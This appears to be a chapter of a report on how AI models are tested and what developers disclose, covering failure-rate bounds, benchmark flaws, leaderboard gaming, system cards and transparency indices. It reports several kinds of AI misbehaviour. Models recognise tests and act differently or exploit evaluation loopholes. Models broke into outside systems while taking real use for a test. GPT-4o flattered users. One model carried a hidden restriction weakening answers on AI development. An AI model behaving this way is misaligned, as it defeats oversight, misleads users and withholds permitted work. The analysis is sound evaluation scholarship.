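An organisation that needs a firm limit on errors therefore still has to impose it from outside the model. A hospital could use ordinary software to reject any summary containing a dose that is not in the patient's record. The software would not catch a real dose attached to the wrong drug, but it would stop every invented dose, regardless of what happened inside the model.

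## What testing can and cannot show

An organisation that cannot inspect a model's internals has to judge it by its behaviour. Testers usually do this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Suppose a model correctly summarises 95 per cent of the letters in a medical benchmark. A hospital that therefore expects about 95 per cent of its own summaries to be correct is assuming that:

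- the benchmark measures the skill it is named after
- the letters are new to the model, which did not train on them
- the test conditions resemble the hospital's
- the hospital will run the version that the developer tested
- the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

Even if all of this is true, the test may be too small to reveal rare failures.

### How many clean trials it takes

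Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the exact number for a bank that wants to show an error rate below one in 1,000, which is 2,995 independent documents without an error.

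| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 75,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The third row uses the threshold from the earlier example, where a model makes fewer ordinary mistakes than staff but occasionally causes a disaster. An organisation would need about 75,000 clean trials to show that such a model does less harm overall than staff.

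The bound is an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and the true rate may be much lower. A model with 3,000 clean trials may never fail, but a model that fails on average once in 1,500 uses would have a 14 per cent chance of the same record. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so a tester who sees one failure in 3,000 trials can claim only that the rate is below about one in 630.

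Several things can make a clean record weaker evidence than it looks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. If the person checking a model's summaries notices only half of the errors, 3,000 clean summaries support a bound of one in 500. Repeated runs also provide less evidence than new tasks, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. If it always did, running each of 300 tasks ten times would provide only as much evidence as 300 trials. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if 60 of the 3,000 letters concern children, the bound for children is one in 20.

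The result also depends on what testers count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each on several models. One model produced gibberish in 6.1 per cent of its outputs. Another almost never produced gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.1 per cent of its outputs. Someone who counts only harmful answers as failures would ignore both figures. The paper multiplies each failure rate by the expected number of uses to predict the number of failures in service. This prediction works only if real users send prompts like those 90.

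### Forecasting failures from small tests

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, tried to learn more from each test request by measuring the chance of a dangerous answer instead of recording a single pass or fail. A model that answers a request safely once might still answer it dangerously one time in 10,000. The researchers could often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gave to each token, without generating thousands of answers.

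The chance of failure on the riskiest request in a sample rose in a regular pattern as the sample grew. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests fails one time in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails one time in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this pattern it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in sample size. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then fail about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60.

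The team used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy helps a developer decide which dangers to fix before release, but it is much less useful for certifying a low failure rate, since an error of that size could mean ten failures a day instead of one. The forecasts rely on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so an unlucky sample can skew them. When the team forecast the risk of the single worst request, it underestimated that risk about a third of the time. The method also assumes that the mix of requests is the same in use as in the test.

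### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark for "medical knowledge" may consist of multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam. A good score is evidence that the model can pass the exam, but a hospital that wants summaries of letters has to assume that a model that does well on the exam will also summarise letters well. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent came with evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

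The review explains how test questions from a seemingly sensible source can mislead. Some benchmarks take problems from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers, which make up most of an accountant's figures.

These percentages describe what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued for it. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. The review is a good reason to ask what evidence supports a particular benchmark, but not to dismiss benchmarks in general.

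A developer can also run many valid tests and leave out the one that matters. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

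OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that none of the company's release tests for the update measured sycophancy. The update generally looked good in the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. The company had therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so both steps were liable to favor flattery.

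OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when other measures looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider early trials with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes make a repeat of this failure less likely, but they help less with a fault that nobody has identified yet, because the only warning may be an experienced tester's vague sense that something is wrong.

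### Familiar questions and rising scores

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure if the questions were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders usually cannot check for it, because most developers do not publish their training data or say how much of it overlaps with the tests.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. Developers came to report scores on it with almost every major model. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped using it because of contamination and faulty marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original repairs from memory.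 OpenAI found flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it audited, a figure the article wrongly applies to the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but it did not stay useful for long either. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reported that the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. To reach 80.3 per cent, the top model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Passing a broken task is poor evidence of skill, so about ten points of that score are hard to interpret.

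A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Keeping test data private did not help benchmarks last longer, which suggests that leaked questions are not the main cause of saturation. Having experts select the questions did help. Models also improve, and developers work on the skills that popular benchmarks measure.

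Pass-or-fail scoring can make saturation worse. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescored published results from eight benchmarks and attributed much of the saturation to this kind of scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, the gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the tests, so a buyer who chooses the third-ranked agent over the fourth may be responding to noise. On another benchmark, the ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when Hu graded them against a median human competitor.

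Companies use coding leaderboard scores to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful. If a model scores 80 per cent overall but 60 per cent on the tasks that auditors trust, a buyer should plan around the lower figure.

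Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve. A very capable model can score high on a saturated benchmark, but an adopter can't tell from the score how capable it is.

### Conditions in the test and in use

With agents, much can depend on conditions that a test score leaves out. Before releasing an agent, a developer may want evidence that it could not complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing resources without permission. Complete successes are rare, so testers divide the task into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what follows if the agent fails every time.

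In one of their examples, a task has four stages and the agent fails ten attempts at each. The team asked how many attempts the agent could make in real use with testers still 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of completing the task was at most 1 per cent. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is at least 169. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is only 10. The same 40 failures are therefore much weaker evidence about an agent that keeps its progress.

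Even that calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this assumption. The same problem affects ordinary tasks, since the models in Zhao's experiments did worse on the same steps when the whole task was longer.

People also change how they use a product after testing ends. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test that represented users well in 2024 could have missed the people most at risk from a flattering model in 2025.

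### The version on the leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula similar to the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

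Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions of the model are identical. The researchers submitted two copies of the same model without telling the site, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but a developer could have published the higher score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high.

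Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, so real differences between versions can add to the advantage. The paper's simulations are less convincing, because it reports a benefit of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The paper discloses this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on the researchers' motives.

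The team also found that training on data from the site improved a model's performance on similar questions far more than on others. Raising the share of such data from none to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A developer can therefore fit a model to the style of a test without showing it the exact questions.

A simpler problem may matter more to an adopter. Singh and colleagues report that nothing guaranteed that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use. An adopter can avoid this mismatch by running its own tests, but only until the supplier updates the model. Suppose a hospital checks 100 summaries a day and its supplier updates the model every 60 days. The hospital can check 6,000 summaries per version, so even if it finds no failures, it cannot show that a version fails less than once in 2,000 uses. To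 show a lower failure rate, it would have to argue that the update changed nothing relevant, or pay for a version that stays fixed.

### Models that recognise a test

The last assumption is that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

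If a model recognises that it is being tested, the 3/n rule can give far too low an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose recognising the test affected a model's choices in 43 per cent of 3,000 clean trials, the rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 in its behavioural tests. A cautious reader would count only the other 1,710, which raises the upper bound from one in 1,000 to one in 570. Even that bound is too low if the model recognises tests of its most dangerous behaviour more easily than the rest. If it recognises all of them, three million clean trials would give no more assurance about real use than three would, because extra trials reduce the uncertainty due to chance but can't correct for a model behaving differently when tested.

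This matters much more for deception and for breaking rules when nobody is watching than for ordinary errors, which tend to show up in tests anyway. Most evidence about deception and rule-breaking also comes from the developer's own tests, which is one reason to want outsiders to review those tests.

Models can also mistake real use for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into outside systems. A model that makes this mistake may take risks that its developer would tolerate only in a test.

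### What tests do well

Tests are much better at comparing two models than at proving that either is safe. Suppose a hospital gives two models the same 500 letters. Model A gets 20 right that Model B gets wrong, B gets 5 right that A gets wrong, and they agree on the rest. Their scores differ by three percentage points. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time. The hospital therefore has good evidence that A is better on letters like these, though 500 trials are too few to learn much about rare disasters. Some flaws in a test also matter less in a comparison, because an unusually easy set of letters raises both models' scores.

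Running the same letters again after an update can catch new faults. The hospital should compare the results letter by letter, because the overall score can hide them. A model might still get 480 of 500 letters right after an update but fail 15 that it used to pass and pass 15 that it used to fail. If the new failures all involve children's doses, the hospital should stop using the model for those letters, even though its overall score is unchanged.

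The most informative trial uses the deployer's own work. Lonkar recommends that a bank introduce a document-reading system in steps. At first, the system processes real documents but nobody acts on its output. Next, staff use the output but check every important figure. The bank then lets the system handle a few low-risk kinds of document alone, and extends this only after further tests. The bank must test again after any change to the model, its instructions, the software around it or the threshold for human review. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tried it in a bank. Its first step still addresses several of the problems above well, because the system receives the same documents it would receive in use, including unpublished ones.

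A local trial can contradict a supplier's figures. The best-known case predates hospitals' adoption of language models. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, sold a statistical model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents reported discrimination between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the tool against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found 0.63. The tool raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis.

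The Michigan team did not need the tool's formula. It compared the tool's scores with what happened to the patients, which any hospital with good records could do. Checking a language model's summaries takes more work, because the records do not show whether a summary was right and a clinician has to read the original notes. Staff who already check each summary before using it can record their corrections with little extra work, and at 100 a day they could reach 3,000 checked summaries in a month. A hospital that needs a failure rate below one in a million cannot confirm that rate in its own trial, because checking the three million summaries required would take 82 years at the same pace.

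Monitoring after release can detect problems that the trial missed. Software can track signs that conditions have changed, such as unfamiliar document layouts or a rise in cases the system passes to staff. Lonkar warns that these signs cannot establish the system's accuracy, so someone also has to check a sample of its output regularly. He also recommends that the bank decide before launch who responds to an alert and who can switch back to the previous version.

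Monitoring detects obvious failures sooner than subtle ones. OpenAI concluded that something was wrong about two days after completing the GPT-4o release, partly because users could see the flattery and complain. A wrong figure in a summary, however, may look normal. If a system produced a million summaries a day, one in 1,000 contained a serious error, and staff checked a random 100 each day, they would find the first error after about ten days on average. By then, the system would have made about 10,000 serious errors.

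## What developers disclose

A developer knows things about its model that no customer's trial could reveal, such as what text the model was trained on and which failures worried its own testers. A hospital that cannot check three million summaries has to rely partly on what the developer publishes. Large developers now release hundreds of pages about a new model, but often leave out what an adopter needs to judge how far the published results apply to its own work.

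### From datasheets to risk reports

In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a standard document describing the data's origin, contents, intended uses and limitations. A datasheet helps people decide whether to train a model on the data. A year later, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which describes a finished model's abilities, limitations and test results for people deciding whether to use it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces system cards back to these two formats. A system card covers safeguards as well as the model. Customers, safety researchers and governments may all have to use the same card.

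Model cards tend to describe the model better than the labor behind it. *ES-Trace* (2026) reports that 26 model cards for code-writing models all scored zero for information on fair wages, although most did well on licensing and acknowledging sources.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. If a hospital's model refuses to answer a question about overdoses, the hospital can check these rules to see whether the developer intended the refusal, but the rules don't show how often the model follows them.

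In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is low, as Anthropic did in August 2026. The main readers are governments and outside experts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that companies do not yet make standardised risk claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. If developers published their evidence, outsiders could at least see how much the low-risk conclusion depends on judgement.

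### What a hospital or bank can learn from a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A hospital's toxicology department can learn from the card, before it buys, that Fable may refuse some of its work.

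System cards also help buyers choose between products. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic reported improvements over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks, but judged the new model no more capable overall than Fable 5. It also reported no new worrying signs of misalignment.

| What Anthropic's cards tell a hospital or bank | What it still has to find out |
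|---|---|
| Which fields the extra safeguards cover | How often they block its own legitimate requests |
| How the model did on the developer's tests | How often it gets the hospital's letters or the bank's loan files wrong |
| How much risk Anthropic thinks the model poses | Whether an outsider with the same evidence would agree |
| Which mistakes Anthropic has corrected in the card | What has changed in the product since the card came out |

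Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model name on figures in three sections. It also corrected the reported setting at which Fable did best on one test. The card lists these changes at the front, which is good practice, but a bank that copied a chart on the first day may have recorded Fable's results as Mythos's.

### Is the model on the card the model in use?

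Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a customer was the one its safety documents described.

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced them. Customers connect to dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025, so they can't tell from the card whether the results apply to the version they use. DeepSeek kept one product name, "deepseek-chat", for 19 months while it released ten different versions under it. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the released product, because it stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for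 dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but customers can't treat those figures as a description of the product.

It is technically possible to tie test results more closely to a specific version of a model. Replicate, a hosting company, gives each version a digital fingerprint, so a tester can record the fingerprint and later request exactly the same version. A developer of closed models that copied this would also need to fingerprint its filters and hidden instructions, and customers would still have to trust that its servers reported the right fingerprint. In the meantime, a bank can ask its supplier to name the tested version in the contract and keep it available. Five of the nine companies documented versions that customers can hold fixed in this way.

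One person scored all the companies, and a second checked the evidence. The study covers only what outsiders can see, so a company that keeps careful internal records may still score badly.

### A hundred indicators and 13 companies

The most detailed comparison of what developers publish is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford University. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures transparency by 100 criteria, called indicators, each worth one point.

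| Domain | Covers | Indicators | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Data, labour, computing power and money used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 |
| Model | Its properties, abilities, risks, safeguards and release | 30 | 13.8 |
| Downstream | Its use, effects, monitoring and rules | 36 | 17.8 |

The team scored each company on its flagship model. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently decided whether each company met each indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases and discussed the rest. Companies could then challenge their draft scores or supply more information, and this step raised scores by almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise.

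The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Most of the best-known developers scored in the middle, including Google with 41 and OpenAI with 35. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, where they met an average of only 15 per cent of the indicators. They met about a quarter of the indicators on how people use the models and on computing power, 29 per cent of those on the models' impact and 31 per cent of those on how they acquired their data. They were much more open about terms of use, acceptable uses and release procedures, which customers and lawyers expect to see.

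Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM provided the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results on abilities help sell a product, while results on risks could be used in lawsuits. An adopter that relies on voluntary disclosure should therefore expect to see more of the flattering results.

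A total score can mislead a buyer because every indicator has the same weight. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use and one point for disclosing whether its model was trained on the test questions. The criteria can also be easy to meet. Every company earned the point for a change log, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies they studied identified safety-relevant changes in such logs. A bank would learn more by comparing suppliers on the ten or so indicators that affect its decision.

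### How far did disclosure really fall?

The average score fell 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. About a third of the drop came from lower scores among the nine companies in both editions, whose average fell from about 55 to 49. The rest came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5 (DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each).

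Even that third is hard to interpret. The team kept nine indicators unchanged, altered 36 and added 55, deliberately making some stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Companies had also released new models, and fewer companies cooperated. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 after it stopped writing its own report and its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. Meta's fell from 60 to 31. The other seven returning companies gained about two points on average, mostly because of large gains by IBM and Writer.

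Some companies withdrew information. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, despite its high score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that foundation model transparency declined in 2025. That is probably right, but individual companies changed much less than the 17-point drop suggests.

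The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Abraham and Bucknall used it in August, and Islam and Zaman (2026) still used its indicators in October in *What Carries Forward?*. They applied the same 24 indicators, all about the first stage of training, to 41 releases of downloadable models, so the criteria did not change between releases. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Meta's first Llama report, for example, named the sources of the training data and gave their proportions. Later Llama reports described the data processing in more detail but did not provide an equivalent list of sources. A reader who relied on the first report could easily be wrong about a later model's training data.

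The two researchers used ChatGPT for a first pass through the documents, then both checked every score. They left out closed models, which many banks and hospitals use, so the figures can't show whether the documentation of those models also got worse.

### The overlap that nobody fully reports

None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and none of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met that criterion either. Some developers had reported the overlap for selected tests, but this earned no credit because it left the other tests unexplained.

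This gap is serious because of contamination. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly, and 300 of the questions were in its training data. If it got 95 per cent of those 300 right, it got only about 74 per cent of the others right. A hospital whose letters are all new to the model should plan around the lower figure. The developer could publish both figures without revealing which books or websites it had used. The lower figure would be an estimate, because reworded copies of a question are harder to find than exact ones, but with a stated method it would be far more useful than no figure.

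A public body can make documentation part of its buying decision. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The 39 models scored from 18 to 38 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest. OpenAI's two open-weight models shared third place with 31, although the company did much worse in the Stanford index with a closed model. The two assessments use different criteria, but buyers should assess the documents for the model they plan to use rather than rely on the company's reputation.

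### What developers report after release

A system card mostly describes a model as it was before the public used it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, looked at what 13 organisations published about the effects of their models once the public was using them. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

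The organisation found that leading developers had made significant progress on sharing how people use their models, but only moderate progress on reporting incidents and violations of their policies. Other developers had made limited progress on reporting incidents. Developers reported cases of child sexual abuse material, but the public could not tell how common other kinds of misuse were. Some also reported security incidents voluntarily, but often overlooked broader harm to users and society.

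Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is an example of what developers publish. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes some of its cases, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such cases help governments and other developers recognise similar threats, but they don't show how often misuse happens, because the company chooses which cases to describe and readers don't know how many others it found or missed.

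A hospital considering a model would want to know how often other hospitals had found dangerous errors in its summaries. Developers may not know this, since a hospital that catches an error has no particular reason to report it. IBM and Writer told the Stanford team that they lacked information about how much their business customers used the models. Developers could therefore fill only part of this gap by publishing more of what they know, and deployers would have to report errors too.

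### Should developers publish their training compute?

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, published on Our World in Data on 7 December 2026, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) propose that developers publish each model's training compute, the number of calculations used to train it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both recently called for openness with the public, and the three writers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic already have these figures and could publish them immediately.

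Their main reason concerns the speed of AI progress. Developers have improved models by using more compute and by finding better methods. If most of the improvement comes from compute, shortages of chips and electricity could slow it down. If most comes from better methods, models could keep improving quickly even without more data centres, and governments would have less time to react. Outsiders currently rely on estimates of compute that can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, so the true figure behind an estimate of 10²⁶ calculations could be as low as about 3 × 10²⁴ or as high as 3 × 10²⁷. Ritchie (2026) adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models have no estimate at all, including nearly all the leading ones from the past year.

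Google gave the Stanford team a reason for withholding its figure, which is that competitors could combine it with other facts to work out how it builds models. A common rule of thumb shows how:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A competitor could calculate D from C and N, but not from C alone. For example, C is 6 × 10²⁴ both for a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens and for one with 50 billion weights trained on 20 trillion. Google's objection is therefore much stronger against publishing all three numbers than against publishing only C.

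A reader of Ritchie's post objected that companies would count calculations in different ways and that a calculation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. The first problem seems solvable, since Google told the Stanford team that it endorsed a counting method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Developers would also need to specify which work the number includes. IBM estimated that one of its models cost $10 million, but only $2 million of that went on the final run of the first training stage, so a figure for that run alone would leave out most of the work.

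Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with auditors checking the figures. Governments would learn more this way, but the system would take longer to set up. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI, which produces many of the current estimates, had already asked researchers to publish how much compute they use.

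The proposal would be useful to people who study or regulate the pace of AI but would do little for a hospital, which can't tell from the amount of training compute whether a model will misread a dose.

### Reasons for publishing less

Developers most often give commercial reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM met all 34 upstream indicators, so companies can evidently publish these details and stay in business. IBM's example is limited, though, because its $10 million model was not competing to be the most capable in the world, and rivals had less to gain from copying it. A stronger argument for disclosure is that adopters mostly don't need to know how a model was built. A developer can disclose how often its model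 invents a citation, or when it changed a filter, without helping rivals build their own models.

Copyright gives developers a strong reason to say little about their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and a company that lists its sources may give evidence to other authors who want to sue. Its interest in secrecy conflicts with the interests of people whose work it may have used unlawfully, though secrecy might also spare it from weak claims that are expensive to defend. Adopters also have a reason to care about the sources, because they may not want to build a service on a model trained on pirated books.

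Google also argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison it. A few poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which websites a developer copies. Publishing the list after training can't affect the finished model, but the developer may well use the same websites for its next model. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing broad categories and proportions, and giving the exact list only to outside reviewers who agree to keep it confidential.

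Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models' weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security. Developers have good reason to keep other information private, such as instructions for getting round a filter or test results that show exactly how to make a weapon.

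Partnership on AI warns that developers increasingly share information privately, often with governments. Private sharing can protect real secrets, but it does not directly help a hospital that does not receive the information.

The last objection is that hardly anyone reads the documents, but they can still be useful as long as someone competent does and tells the others. Even a regular reviewer of system cards admits, in the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, to skipping parts of the 319-page card for those models, and a busy hospital manager is unlikely to read more. Yet researchers found the card's paragraph about weakened answers on AI development within hours of its release, and Anthropic changed its policy.

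Business customers may be able to get more information than the public does. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more because their customers ask for it and take on some of the risk. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee disclosure. A large bank can make the information a condition of its contract, while a small clinic usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

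### Who needs to know what

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should first decide who a report is for and what decision it should inform. They want reports to focus on information that could change that decision, and to appear on a regular schedule in a form that lets readers compare companies and years. The principle is sound, though both writers have ties to Partnership on AI and their article promotes its draft recommendations for company reporting.

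| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to act on an answer | The model's name, its known limits and links to sources |
| Deployer | Whether to adopt a model and when to test it again | Error rates by task and severity, overlap with test data, dated notices of changes |
| Affected person | Whether to challenge a decision | The fact that AI played a part, the data it used and the reason for the result |
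| Researcher | Whether a developer's claims are true | Test methods, prompts and code, and details of data and compute |
| Regulator | Whether to step in | Incidents, risk results and confidential details of safeguards |

Developers cannot meet all of these needs. A person refused a loan has to get the reason from the bank, since the developer does not know they applied. The bank may need information meant for investors, because it depends on its supplier staying in business. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic's October share filing did not reveal how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, even though more than 40 per cent of its revenue comes through their marketplaces.

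A company that writes for a particular audience also has more power to decide what that audience doesn't need to know. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development affected very little traffic, so an employee preparing a four-page summary for hospitals could reasonably have left it out. A hospital using the model to develop its own AI tools would then have had no warning. Developers can avoid this by publishing the summary alongside the full card and linking each point to its evidence. The hospital's engineers could then search the other 315 pages, even if its managers read only the summary.

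## Disclosure laws and outside checks

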